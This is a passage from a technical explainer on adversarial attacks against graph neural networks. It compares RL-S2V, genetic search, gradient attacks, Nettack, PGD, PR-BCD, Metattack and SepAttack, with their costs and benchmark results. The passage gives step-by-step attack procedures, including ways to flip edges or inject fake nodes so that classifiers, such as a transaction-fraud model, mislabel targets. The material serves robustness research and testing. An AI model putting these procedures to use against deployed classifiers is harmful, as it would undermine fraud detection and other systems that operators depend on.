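Dai and colleagues trained one pair of functions on all the practice graphs together to maximise the total reward. This lets the attack work on new graphs. The learned weights apply to node vectors and don't depend on a node's identity or the graph's size, so the attacker can use them to score the nodes of any graph with the same kinds of features. The reward is needed only for training, so afterwards the attacker can run steps 1 to 4 on an unseen graph and submit the result without first querying the target about that graph.

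This meets the conditions of the restricted black box, but the attacker may still need some queries. The strategy also transfers only if the target makes the same kinds of mistake on the new graphs as on the practice graphs, because the attacker can't learn anything general from mistakes that are peculiar to each graph.

### What the costs leave out

Dai and colleagues measure efficiency by the time taken to propose one attack, which makes RL-S2V look as efficient as GeneticAlg. The last column of the table lists work that this measure does not count or does not show clearly.

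| Method | Access to the target model | Cost per attack | Further work |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandSampling | None | Constant | Checking the rules |
| GradArgmax | White box | At least \|V\|² | Working backwards through the network |
| GeneticAlg | Confidence scores | \|V\| + \|E\| | About 1,000 queries per attack |
| RL-S2V | Labels in training, then none | \|V\| + \|E\| | Training the attacker |

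RL-S2V can require a lot of training. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) used it for comparison and trained it for 100,000 steps on each dataset, separately for each budget up to five. If every step took one query, training for one budget would use as many queries as GeneticAlg makes in 100 attacks. In that study, RL-S2V was trained on a substitute GCN, so the training sent no queries to the target.

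*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* found that, on the task of counting pieces, RL-S2V needed orders of magnitude more queries than the paper's own query-based attack, because RL-S2V first had to learn its strategy by querying the target about practice graphs. In *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a reinforcement-learning attack needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries as the paper's own method for similar success. Learning a strategy therefore makes most sense when the attacker has many graphs to attack, or can't query the target about the graphs they want to attack. For a handful of graphs with confidence scores available, a direct search needs fewer queries.

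Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) released the code for repeating their experiments as *graph adversarial attack*. It includes separate programs for attacking graphs and nodes, along with the trained target models. The code requires PyTorch 0.3.1, a very old version of the machine-learning library. DeepRobust, a library of attacks and defences, includes an adapted version of RL-S2V.

### Later attacks that learn by reinforcement

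Later researchers kept the idea of learning an attack but gave the attacker different moves. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an attacker can more easily create fake accounts than alter links between real ones. Their method, NIPA, is a poisoning attack that adds fake nodes to the training graph. In each move, it chooses a fake node, a node to link it to and a false label for the fake node, using a separate Q-function for each choice. With 28 fake nodes in Cora-ML, choosing these separately requires 2,873 scores instead of one for each of about 556,000 combinations. Since a poisoning attack may add hundreds of edges, NIPA gives a reward after each one, +1 if the accuracy of the attacker's own simulated classifier falls and −1 otherwise. Adding fake nodes equal to 10% of the real ones lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML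 from 85.4% to 69.8%, while linking them at random lowered it to 75.6%.

ReWatt, which Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring*, replaces flips with rewiring. Each move deletes an edge between two nodes and links one of them to a node two steps away, so the number of edges stays the same. The attacker receives +1 for success and a small penalty for each unsuccessful move, and the attack stops as soon as the predicted label changes. On IMDB-MULTI, a set of social networks, one rewiring changed the GCN's prediction for 23.0% of the test graphs. RL-S2V, given two flips to make the comparison fair, changed it for 2.0%. On REDDIT-MULTI-5K, the two methods tied at the larger budgets.

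On IMDB-MULTI, RL-S2V's success rate fell from 6.0% with four flips to 3.3% with six. A larger budget can't weaken the best possible attack, so the drop must come from the attacker's training or from chance. A tester who sees this pattern in a learned attack should suspect that the attack is weak before concluding that the GCN is robust.

G2A2C, introduced by Ju, Fan and colleagues (2022) in *Let Graph be the Go Board*, is an evasion attack that generates the fake node's features as well as its edges. It queries the target directly instead of training a substitute. Its reward is the change in loss after each new edge, so it needs the target's confidence scores. Dai and colleagues had found actor-critic learning less stable than Q-learning, but Ju and colleagues chose it because Q-learning would have to value every possible action, and there are too many possible feature vectors. A single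 fake node with one edge raised a GCN's error rate on Cora from 18.4% to 36.3%. NIPA, adapted to the same setting, raised it to only 18.6%. With the features that G2A2C had generated, NIPA reached 25.3%, so much of G2A2C's gain came from the features.

Results from a recent successor support the same conclusion. Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, designed TIRBA to choose features and edges jointly. It steers the fake node's features towards the average for the class to which the model gives the second-highest probability. In their tests on Cora, TIRBA raised a GCN's error rate from 19.8% to 63.8%, compared with 33.1% for G2A2C. But those tests allowed only one edge, which always goes to the target, so TIRBA had no edges to choose. Removing the guidance towards the second class also weakened the attack more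 than removing any other component. A gradient-based attack reached 48.0% in the same comparison, well above G2A2C, so reinforcement learning doesn't by itself make an attack strong.

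## What the 2018 attacks did to trained networks

Dai and colleagues tried their four attacks on undefended networks trained for either graph or node classification. For graph classification, they invented a task in which the right answer is always known. For node classification, they used real-world graphs and let the attacker delete a single edge.

### Counting the pieces of a random graph

The invented task is to count a graph's connected components, or separate pieces. The dataset has 15,000 random graphs, 5,000 each with one, two and three pieces, and the experiment covers three sizes of graph. The target is structure2vec with two to five rounds of updates. The attacker can make any change that leaves the count the same. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* repeated the test on the smallest graphs, allowing one edge change per graph to match the original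 settings. The developers of GraphCL, a method of training on randomly altered graphs, later reused the task.

The table gives the percentage of 1,500 test graphs that the network classified correctly.

| Nodes | Rounds | No attack | RandSampling | GradArgmax | GeneticAlg | RL-S2V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 | 2 | 93.20 | 78.73 | 69.47 | 39.87 | 42.93 |
| 15–20 | 3 | 98.20 | 92.27 | 64.60 | 39.07 | 41.93 |
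| 15–20 | 4 | 98.87 | 95.13 | 95.80 | 65.33 | 70.20 |
| 15–20 | 5 | 99.07 | 97.67 | 97.67 | 85.87 | 91.27 |
| 40–50 | 2 | 92.60 | 73.60 | 73.93 | 59.53 | 61.00 |
| 40–50 | 3 | 96.20 | 78.60 | 64.80 | 55.67 | 59.20 |
| 40–50 | 4 | 97.53 | 82.80 | 70.53 | 53.70 | 58.73 |
| 40–50 | 5 | 97.93 | 85.73 | 75.47 | 42.48 | 49.47 |
| 90–100 | 2 | 94.60 | 74.47 | 72.00 | 65.47 | 66.07 |
| 90–100 | 3 | 97.47 | 74.13 | 66.20 | 63.20 | 64.07 |
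| 90–100 | 4 | 98.73 | 80.93 | 67.80 | 61.60 | 64.47 |
| 90–100 | 5 | 98.20 | 82.80 | 68.07 | 61.13 | 64.67 |

On the smallest graphs with two rounds, GeneticAlg made 57% of the previously correct predictions wrong. RL-S2V was almost as effective, although it needs only the predicted labels.

RandSampling looks much weaker, but it had only one attempt per graph. When *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* gave random search up to 400 queries, it became a very strong baseline. That makes sense, because a 20-node graph has only 190 pairs of nodes to flip. GeneticAlg makes about 1,000 queries, enough to try every single-pair flip several times on the smallest graphs. A 100-node graph has 4,950 pairs, so the same number of queries covers a much smaller share of the possible flips.

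### More rounds protected only the small graphs

The effect of depth on accuracy under GeneticAlg varies with graph size. On graphs of 15–20 nodes, accuracy rises from 39.87% with two rounds to 85.87% with five. On graphs of 40–50 nodes, it falls from 59.53% to 42.48% as depth increases, although accuracy without an attack improves. On the largest graphs, depth makes little difference.

Part of the reason may be that five rounds let each node in a small graph receive information from most of its piece, while in a larger graph much of the piece stays out of range. *What graph neural networks cannot learn* (Loukas, 2019) proves that, to verify that part of a graph is connected, a network of fixed width can need a depth that grows with the number of nodes. The proof concerns worst-case graphs and networks without pooling, so it doesn't give the depth needed here, but it is a reason to doubt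 that a depth that works for 15 nodes will work for 50.

Limited reach could explain why the protection disappears, but not why five rounds did worse than two on graphs of 40–50 nodes. Five rounds may have done worse because each extra round spreads the effect of a changed edge to more nodes, and structure2vec has no degree weights to dampen it.

RandSampling makes one blind attempt whatever the graph's size, yet against the five-round network it left accuracy at 97.67% on the smallest graphs and 82.80% on the largest. Better searching therefore doesn't fully explain why larger graphs are more fragile. Part of the reason may be that structure2vec sums its node vectors. *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* (Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues, 2025) derives upper limits on how far a GCN's output moves on average when an attacker changes node features. With sum pooling,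 the limit grows as graphs become larger or denser. Average pooling divides it by the number of nodes, although no pooling method was best for every graph and attack. These limits apply to feature changes, so they are only suggestive for attacks on edges.

Dai and colleagues give one figure per setting, with no measure of how much it varies between training runs. With 1,500 test graphs, sampling error is about 2.5 percentage points, far less than the 17-point fall between two and five rounds on graphs of 40–50 nodes, but a different training run might have given a different pattern. Robustness measured on small graphs may not carry over to larger ones.

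### What the network may have learned instead of counting

A network can get 98% of these graphs right without having learned to count pieces. Every node in the task has the same feature, so the network can use only the pattern of edges. Loukas notes that such a network can't distinguish two triangles from one hexagon, because every node in both has two neighbours. Two triangles are two pieces and a hexagon is one, so structure2vec can't count correctly on every graph, however many rounds it runs.

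Subtracting the number of edges from the number of nodes would give the number of pieces in many graphs. The exact count is always nodes minus edges plus independent rings, so if rings are rare, the shortcut is usually right. A network that sums over nodes can compute it easily.

Suppose a graph has five nodes, three in a chain and two joined as a pair. It has three edges, so subtracting edges from nodes gives the correct number of pieces, 5 − 3 = 2. If an attacker joins the ends of the chain to make a triangle, the graph still has two pieces, but the shortcut gives 5 − 4 = 1.

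Some of the evidence fits the shortcut explanation. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* found that successful attacks on this task added edges more often than they deleted them, and often formed rings, which were uncommon in the original graphs. Dai and colleagues show three attacks by RL-S2V, each of which adds an edge inside a piece. The network's answer fell from two to one in one case and from three to two in another, as expected if it was using the shortcut, but rose from one to two in the third, which the shortcut doesn't explain. Dai and colleagues released the trained networks, so the explanation could be tested.

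Their explanation is that a network with four rounds did not efficiently capture four-step information, since two of the added edges joined nodes that had been four steps apart. But four rounds of structure2vec reach only three steps, so the network could not have captured that information at all.

### Why GradArgmax was weak on whole graphs

GradArgmax has full access to the network, yet on the smallest graphs it did no better than one random change when the network used four or five rounds of message passing. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the pooling step. The network sums the node vectors to get the vector for the whole graph, so the loss has the same gradient with respect to every node's final vector. The score for a pair of nodes then depends mostly on their own vectors, which are also similar in this task because all nodes start with the same feature. Many pairs therefore have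 nearly equal scores, which gives the attacker little basis for choosing between them.

Pooling can't be the whole explanation. On the largest graphs with four or five rounds, GradArgmax came within 3.4 points of RL-S2V. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* tested a similar gradient attack on three real datasets, with larger budgets. The gradient attack beat the genetic attack on all three against a graph isomorphism network, which also pools by summing. On COLLAB, a set of collaboration networks, the gradient attack cut accuracy from 80.80% to 54.00%, while the genetic attack cut it to 72.34%.

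In the three-node example, the gradient only exaggerated the effect of the new edge, but it can also get the direction of the effect wrong. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found flips that raised the loss when the gradient predicted a fall.

### Deleting one edge from a real network

The node classification tests used a GCN on three citation networks, Citeseer, Cora and Pubmed, and on Finance, the transaction network with 2.4 million nodes. In Finance, the nodes are buyers, sellers and credit cards, and the classifier has to separate normal transactions from abnormal ones. There were 1,000 target nodes in each citation network and 812 in Finance. For each target, the attacker could delete one edge within two steps of that node.

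| Accuracy (%) | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.60 | 81.00 | 79.90 | 88.67 |
| RandSampling | 67.60 | 78.50 | 79.00 | 87.44 |
| GradArgmax | 63.00 | 71.30 | 72.40 | 86.33 |
| GeneticAlg | 63.70 | 71.20 | 72.30 | 85.96 |
| RL-S2V | 62.70 | 71.20 | 72.80 | 85.43 |
| Exhaustive search | 62.50 | 70.70 | 71.80 | 85.22 |

Exhaustive search tries every permitted deletion, so no attack under the same rules can do more damage. For 103 of the 810 Cora papers that the GCN had classified correctly, exhaustive search found a deletion that made the GCN misclassify the paper. RL-S2V and GeneticAlg each succeeded on 98 of these 103 papers, GradArgmax on 97 and RandSampling on 25.

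A tester who had run only RandSampling would have seen a drop of 2.5 points and might have called the GCN robust. The exhaustive result shows that a better attack could have found almost nothing more on Cora, so the test can't separate the three stronger methods. It also proves that no permitted deletion can make the GCN misclassify the other 707 papers.

The search is feasible because the rules allow so few changes. If a paper has four neighbours and each has three others, there are only 16 edges to try. Dai and colleagues report that accuracy would fall to 60% or lower with two changes. If the attacker can make more changes or add edges, trying every combination soon becomes impractical.

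Exact verifiers can extend this limit slightly. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) describes a program that first marks every edge the attacker could change as unknown. It then checks whether any way of filling in the unknowns, within the budget, could change the prediction. If the check is inconclusive, the program fixes one of the unknown edges and tries again, which lets it rule out large groups of graphs at once. In the worst case, the work still doubles with every unknown edge. The problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and exact verification remains limited to very small networks of about three layers.

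*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* checked all pairs of deletions for three-layer networks on Cora in under 40 seconds per node, but considered only one alternative class for each node.

GradArgmax did much better here than on whole graphs. The loss depends on a single node's vector, so pooling doesn't spread the gradient over the graph, and neighbours with different words give different gradients. The small budget also helped. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that a later gradient attack outperformed their evolutionary search when each target allowed one change, but did worse when it allowed two or more. On Finance, however, GradArgmax did only about two-thirds of the possible damage.

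A GCN's changed prediction after a successful attack can be reasonable. In one example from Dai and colleagues, GradArgmax removed one neighbour from the target's own class, and the prediction changed even though other neighbours from that class remained, which they call over-sensitive. In another, the deleted edge had connected the target to a large group of nodes from its own class two steps away, and they consider the new prediction reasonable.

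### Transfer to new graphs and nodes

The results above come from the same test graphs and nodes on which RL-S2V learned its strategy. Dai and colleagues then applied the strategy to new graphs and nodes without querying the target network again.

On the component-counting task, the strategy transferred almost perfectly. For the smallest graphs with two rounds, it cut accuracy on 150 new graphs from 94.67% to 44.00%, while one random change cut it to 78.00%. For graphs of 40–50 nodes with five rounds, it cut accuracy from 98.67% to 44.67%. Across all 12 settings, accuracy under attack was within five points of the earlier figure, and usually slightly lower. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the network makes consistent mistakes. But the new graphs came from the same random generator, which makes transfer easier.

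The results were more mixed on the real networks. The new targets were 500 papers in each citation network and 800 nodes in Finance. The table shows the GCN's percentage accuracy on these targets.

| Network | No attack | RandSampling | RL-S2V | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 72.60 | 68.00 | 66.00 | 62.60 |
| Cora | 80.20 | 78.40 | 75.00 | 70.80 |
| Pubmed | 80.40 | 79.00 | 74.00 | 71.00 |
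| Finance | 91.88 | 90.75 | 89.10 | 88.88 |

On Cora, RL-S2V achieved 55% of the possible damage on new papers, against 95% on the papers it had trained on. On Citeseer and Pubmed it achieved about two-thirds, and on Finance more than 90%. So a good part of its near-perfect score on the citation networks depended on having already queried the GCN about the papers it attacked.

### Reading these numbers today

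The drops in accuracy on the real networks are shares of all test nodes, including those the GCN had already misclassified. Later papers often count only predictions that were correct before the attack. By that measure, the success rate of exhaustive search rises from 10.3% to 12.7% on Cora and from 3.5% to 3.9% on Finance. An attacker who could either add or delete one edge would do at least as much damage, so these figures are minimums for one-edge attacks.

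Three of the four real datasets are small citation networks, and one of these, Pubmed, is a questionable test of whether a classifier needs edges. *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks (2024)* found that a well-tuned network that ignores the graph nearly solves Pubmed. Edge attacks cannot affect such a network, so an operator could avoid the eight-point loss on Pubmed by ignoring the edges. On Cora and Citeseer, ignoring them would still reduce accuracy substantially.

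The Finance dataset is closer to what a real attacker would target, but its overall accuracy counts two kinds of error together. A fraudster wants an abnormal transaction to be classified as normal, and we can't tell from a 3.5-point drop in accuracy how often that happened.

Accuracy dropped much further in the component-counting experiments, but these used one artificial task in which nodes have no distinguishing features. The results show that a network can be highly accurate on clean graphs and still be extremely fragile. They are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed on molecules or social networks, or against a GCN.

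The 2018 attacks are also outdated. They came close to the maximum possible effect when the attacker could delete one edge, but this doesn't show that they are strong when the attacker can make more changes. Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared a genetic search of the 2018 design with their own on Cora-ML, allowing changes equal to 5% of the edges that touch the attacked papers. The older design left accuracy at 78.86%, while theirs cut it to 52.95%. Most of the gain came from judging candidate changes by the network's accuracy instead of its loss. That modification alone cut accuracy to 54.02%. An attacker who maximises the total loss can waste changes on papers that the network already gets wrong.

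## Choosing a stronger attack on edges or node features

To attack edges, a tester who can see the model should now start with projected gradient descent, or with its memory-saving version, PR-BCD, if the graph is large. Nettack is still useful when the attacker can't see the model and wants to mislead it about a single node. Metattack is the usual choice when the attacker changes the graph before training. Like GradArgmax, all four use a model's weights to find harmful changes, but they search more carefully.

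### Nettack

Zügner and colleagues designed Nettack to attack one node at a time. The attacker trains a substitute GCN that has two layers and no activation function. Without ReLU, the two weight matrices merge into a single matrix W, and the class scores before the softmax are simply

Â²XW

The attacker wants the target's score for some wrong class to exceed its score for the true class. Nettack computes the exact difference between these scores after each permitted edge flip and makes the flip that most favours the wrong class. It then recomputes the differences on the changed graph and repeats until the budget runs out. The calculation is fast because a flip changes only a few entries in the target's row of Â², and the attacker can update each one in constant time.

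Exact scores avoid the kind of gradient error that made GradArgmax choose wrongly in the three-node graph. Zügner and colleagues found such errors were also common on real data.

Nettack can also change node features, such as the words recorded for a paper. At each step it compares the best edge flip with the best feature flip and makes whichever scores higher. In the Nettack paper's tests, edge flips did more damage than feature flips, and combining the two did the most damage.

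Two filters keep the changes inconspicuous. The first fits a power law to the node degrees before and after an edge flip, and rejects the flip if a statistical test finds more than a tiny difference. The second allows a new word only if it often appears alongside the paper's existing words. Nettack added words such as "david" to papers on neural networks without this filter, and words such as "probabilistic" and "bayesian" with it.

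On Cora-ML, a GCN classified 90% of the target nodes correctly before the attack and 1% after it. The budget was the target's degree plus two, and the GCN was retrained on the changed graph. Adding random edges to nodes of other classes left accuracy at 61%. When the attacker could manipulate only five of the target's neighbours, it was 67%. (With a budget this large, the target's true class may have changed as well.)

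Nettack has two main weaknesses. Its scores are exact only for the linear substitute network, so a flip that harms the substitute may not harm the real network. It is also slow, and the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) concludes that it can't handle large graphs.

### Projected gradient descent

Nettack never reconsiders a flip once it has made it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, adapted to edges, adjusts all the possible flips together and commits to none until the end:

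1. Give every pair of nodes a number s between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping that pair.
2. Run the network with these fractional flips and compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to every s.
3. Move every s a small step in the direction that makes the network's predictions worse.
4. Project the numbers back to the budget. To do this, subtract the same amount from every s and replace any result below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1. Choose the amount so that the total equals the budget, or subtract nothing if the total is already within it.
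5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 200 times.
6. Flip each pair at random with its final probability. Do this 20 times, discard any graph that exceeds the budget, and keep the most harmful of the rest.

Suppose the budget is one flip and three pairs have the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 after step 3. Their total is 1.7, which exceeds the budget. Subtracting 0.25 from each gives 0.65, 0.35 and −0.05, and setting the negative value to 0 brings the total to 1. Because the total is capped, an increase in one pair's value can reduce another's, even if the other was high in earlier rounds.

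Xu and colleagues let each attack change 5% of the edges in Cora. A GCN misclassified 18.2% of the test papers before the attack, 25.2% after a greedy gradient attack and 28.0% after PGD. DICE, a simple method that deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, raised the error rate only to 18.9%.

### Why the attack loss matters

The attack loss is the quantity the attacker tries to increase. A common choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true class. It often works well for a single target, but in a global attack it can direct changes to nodes already misclassified.

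Suppose there are two classes and the attacker can make only one of two flips. The first lowers p from 0.05 to 0.01 for a paper that the network already misclassifies, which raises the loss by 1.61 but causes no new error. The second causes an error by lowering p from 0.55 to 0.45 for another paper, but raises the loss by only 0.20. An attacker maximizing cross-entropy would choose the first flip.

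Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, found this pattern when they attacked a GCN on Pubmed with a budget of 1% of the edges. They also showed that some obvious replacements have faults. The plain margin, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score, still rewards pushing misclassified nodes further from the true class. The Carlini–Wagner loss stops counting a node once it is misclassified, but it weights all correctly classified nodes equally. An attacker can therefore use the whole budget on confident predictions without changing any of them.

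They recommend two other losses. Masked cross-entropy is the average cross-entropy over only the nodes that the network still classifies correctly. The tanh margin is the tanh of the plain margin, so the loss changes fastest near the decision boundary and levels off on both sides. The table gives a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML, which was 82.7% before any attack.

| Attack and loss | 1% of edges | 5% of edges | 10% of edges |
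|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, cross-entropy | 81.4 | 77.1 | 73.6 |
| Greedy, masked cross-entropy | 79.5 | 71.3 | 64.1 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 81.5 | 76.7 | 72.0 |
| PGD, Carlini–Wagner | 81.8 | 78.4 | 75.1 |
| PGD, masked cross-entropy | 80.8 | 76.0 | 73.6 |
| PGD, tanh margin | 79.7 | 72.6 | 66.2 |

The greedy attack here is similar to GradArgmax. At the two larger budgets, changing the greedy attack's loss roughly doubled the damage and made the attack slightly stronger than the best version of PGD. So a 2018-style greedy gradient attack can still be competitive on an undefended GCN if it uses a suitable loss.

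Masked cross-entropy helps the greedy attack much more than PGD because of PGD's projection step. Once a node is misclassified, it no longer contributes to the gradient, so the flips responsible stop gaining weight. The projection keeps subtracting from them, and eventually the node is classified correctly again. The tanh margin avoids this because it still provides a gradient for nodes just past the decision boundary.

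Cross-entropy is still worth trying on defended networks. Geisler and colleagues computed edge flips against an ordinary GCN and applied them to a network that gives less weight to outlying neighbours. With PGD and a 10% budget, the defended network's accuracy was 74.5% under the cross-entropy attack and 75.8% under the tanh margin attack. A tester should run both and report the lower accuracy.

### PR-BCD for large graphs

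PGD stores a number for every pair of nodes. On Pubmed, with 19,717 nodes, this takes about 20 GB of memory. For arXiv, a citation network with about 169,000 nodes, the full adjacency matrix alone would take 115 GB, while a list of the existing edges takes 23 MB.

Projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which Geisler and colleagues introduced, runs PGD on a random block of node pairs. After each step it keeps the pairs that have gained weight and replaces the others with new random pairs. If more than half of the block has gained weight, it drops the weakest so that it can still replace half. After a set number of rounds it stops replacing pairs and fine-tunes the ones it has. The memory it needs on top of the network's own grows with the block size instead of the square of the number of nodes.

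The block can be a tiny fraction of all possible node pairs. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked a defended GCN on the arXiv graph with a block of one million pairs, about one in 14,000. They ran the attack for 200 rounds and then for another 50 with the block fixed. Geisler and colleagues found that on small graphs, PR-BCD did about as well as full PGD over a wide range of block sizes. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, where running more rounds could compensate for a small block.

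The block has to be larger than the budget, which can be a problem when the budget is a share of millions of edges. A greedy variant, GR-BCD, avoids this by making some flips permanent in each round.

On Products, a graph with 2.4 million nodes, changing about 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60%, roughly what a neural network achieves without using the edges. PR-BCD also works as a local attack. On Cora-ML, it was slightly stronger than Nettack against every neural network and budget that Geisler and colleagues tried. With a budget of half the target's degree, it misled a GCN on 65% of the targets.

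### Metattack for poisoning

PGD and PR-BCD normally treat the network's weights as fixed, but a poisoning attacker needs to know how a flip would affect the network after training. Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann's *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019), calculates this by working backwards through training.

The attacker trains the same kind of linear substitute model as in Nettack and records each training step. Each step updates the weights using a gradient that depends on the graph, so the attacker can trace these dependencies back to the initial weights and calculate how a small change in any edge would affect the loss after training. This derivative is called the meta-gradient. The attacker makes the permitted flip with the most harmful meta-gradient, then repeats the calculation for the next flip. A permitted flip must pass Nettack's test on the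 degree distribution and must not leave any node without edges.

The attacker doesn't know the labels of the test nodes, so Metattack has two versions. One raises the loss on the labelled training nodes, assuming that a network that fails there will probably fail elsewhere. The other, Meta-Self, predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes and then raises the loss against those predictions.

The published formulas define an attack loss to minimise but then choose the flip with the highest score. Following them literally would help the network. An implementation should compute the score from the gradient of the loss that the attacker wants to raise.

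The attack can make a GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that ignores edges, even when the attacker knows nothing about the GCN. But it has to work back through training, which takes a lot of time and memory. One shortcut treats the final weights as fixed, which ignores how the graph affects training. Another adds up the gradients from each training step without tracing how one step affects the next. For larger graphs, *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) applies PR-BCD to poisoning, and Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest using fewer training steps in the calculation.

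An alternative that needs little computation is to run an evasion attack and then train a new network on the changed graph. When Geisler and colleagues did this with PR-BCD on Cora-ML, again with half the target's degree as the budget, the success rate rose from 65% to 79%. Using a poisoning attack for evasion is less promising. In Xu and colleagues' test on Cora, Meta-Self raised a fixed GCN's error rate to 22.7%, less than the greedy attack did.

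### Changing node features

Some attackers can edit a node's features but not its links. If the features are binary, as in Cora, the attacker can only add or remove whole words, and the natural budget is the number of these flips. In Nettack's linear substitute model, the effects of word flips add up as long as the strongest wrong class stays the same. The gradient then gives the exact effect of each flip, so the best flips are easy to choose.

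Continuous features, such as word frequencies or sensor readings, can change by any amount. The usual budget limits the Frobenius norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Ordinary PGD works well here because the attacker doesn't need to turn fractions into whole flips at the end.

Mafi and colleagues found a formula for the best feature attack on a simplified GCN, which they call the separation principle. With no activation functions, a change ΔX in the features moves the output of an L-layer network by

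Â^L ΔX W

where W is the product of the network's weight matrices. If the squared changes can add up to at most γ, the largest shift comes from changing feature j of node i by

√(γ/D) × √dᵢ × wⱼ

Here dᵢ is the node's degree including its self-loop, and D is the sum of these degrees over all nodes. The numbers wⱼ describe the combination of features that W amplifies most. The node's share depends only on the graph and the feature direction only on the weights, so the attacker can compute them separately. A node of degree 16 receives twice the change of a node of degree 4. (Because of the self-loops, these nodes have 15 neighbours and three.)

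The square root comes from the degree weights in Â. If every node j starts with the value √dⱼ, node i receives √dⱼ/√(dᵢdⱼ), or 1/√dᵢ, from each of its dᵢ contributors, including itself. These add up to √dᵢ, so the pattern passes through every layer unchanged. In a connected graph, a change that follows any other pattern shrinks in each layer.

The result depends on a simplified analysis that removes ReLU and allows fractional changes even to binary features. The analysis also maximises the shift in the output instead of the number of errors, and a large shift may leave many predictions unchanged.

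The formula's upper limit on the shift doesn't always hold for the real network when it has two or more layers, although Mafi and colleagues say it does. Suppose a network has one input x, computes x and −x in its hidden layer, and adds the two together. Without ReLU the output is always 0, so the formula gives a limit of 0 for any attack. With ReLU the output is the absolute value of x, which an attacker can easily change, so the formula can't serve as a certificate of robustness.

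### How SepAttack performs

SepAttack is built on this formula. To attack a single node, it replaces the degree factor with a measure of how strongly each editable node influences the target. It also replaces the feature direction with the difference between the weights for the true class and those for the strongest wrong class.

Mafi and colleagues tested this version on 40 correctly classified nodes per dataset, allowing up to five word flips for each. With five flips to the target's own words, it succeeded on 23.0% of targets in Cora, compared with 19.5% for Nettack limited to features. On CiteSeer, the rates were 19.5% and 10.5%. SepAttack took about 5 milliseconds per target on Cora, and Nettack took about 350.

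For a single target, SepAttack scores each word flip with the same formula that Nettack uses for features, so the higher success rate probably doesn't come from better scoring. The difference may come from Nettack's filter on new words or from its separately trained substitute. Both success rates are low compared with those of edge attacks, so a tester whose threat model includes edges shouldn't rely on word flips alone.

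For global attacks, SepAttack is weaker than PGD. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a GCN lost when the Frobenius norm of the change was 10. All the attacks could make fractional changes, although the features of Cora and CiteSeer are binary.

| Dataset | Accuracy before attack (%) | SepAttack | One gradient step | PGD with 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.6 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
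| CiteSeer | 74.6 | 12.5 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| Cora-ML | 85.5 | 57.4 | 50.0 | 76.2 |
| Pubmed | 86.1 | 43.7 | 47.8 | 64.1 |

PGD did more damage than SepAttack on all four datasets, and a single gradient step did more on two of them. SepAttack did better on three small networks of university web pages, where linked pages usually belong to different classes. The average error rate it caused there was 6.5 to 11.9 points higher than under the best gradient attack. The theorem can't explain this advantage because it requires the largest eigenvalue of the normalised adjacency matrix to be exactly 1, and Mafi and colleagues report values above 2 for these networks.

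The degree factor contributes less than the theory might suggest. Giving every node the same change, in the same feature direction, made the attack only 3 to 10 points weaker. Choosing the nodes' shares at random weakened the attack much more, leaving accuracy on Cora-ML at 74.3% instead of 28.1%. Random shares include both positive and negative changes, which partly cancel out when the network combines neighbours.

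SepAttack also transferred well to other GNNs on the datasets with continuous features. On Cora-ML and Pubmed, changes computed against a GCN did 97% to 104% as much damage to four other types of GNN as to the GCN. PGD's changes transferred about as well. With binary features, SepAttack kept only 27% to 73% of its effect on Cora and 20% to 43% on CiteSeer, while PGD kept at least 64% on both.

Mafi and colleagues also used the formula for adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs. Their method, SepAT, recomputes the worst feature change at every training step. It then penalises the network if adding or subtracting that change moves its outputs for the labelled nodes. Penalising large weights instead wouldn't help, because smaller weights shrink the effect of the attack and the gaps between classes by the same factor.

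| Dataset | Normal training, no attack | SepAT, no attack | Normal training, SepAttack | SepAT, SepAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7 | 82.2 | 16.0 | 41.3 |
| CiteSeer | 69.9 | 68.2 | 15.4 | 33.2 |
| Pubmed | 78.1 | 75.9 | 40.6 | 42.6 |

The gains on Cora and CiteSeer are large, but the test used the same attack as the training. Mafi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try attacks in other feature directions. Since PGD was stronger than this attack against undefended networks, the results don't show that SepAT would withstand a stronger attack. The baseline also depends heavily on the set-up. SepAttack reduced an undefended GCN's accuracy on Cora to 16.0% here, but only to 65.4% in the earlier comparison, which used the same budget but split the training and test nodes differently.

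### When the attacker can only add nodes

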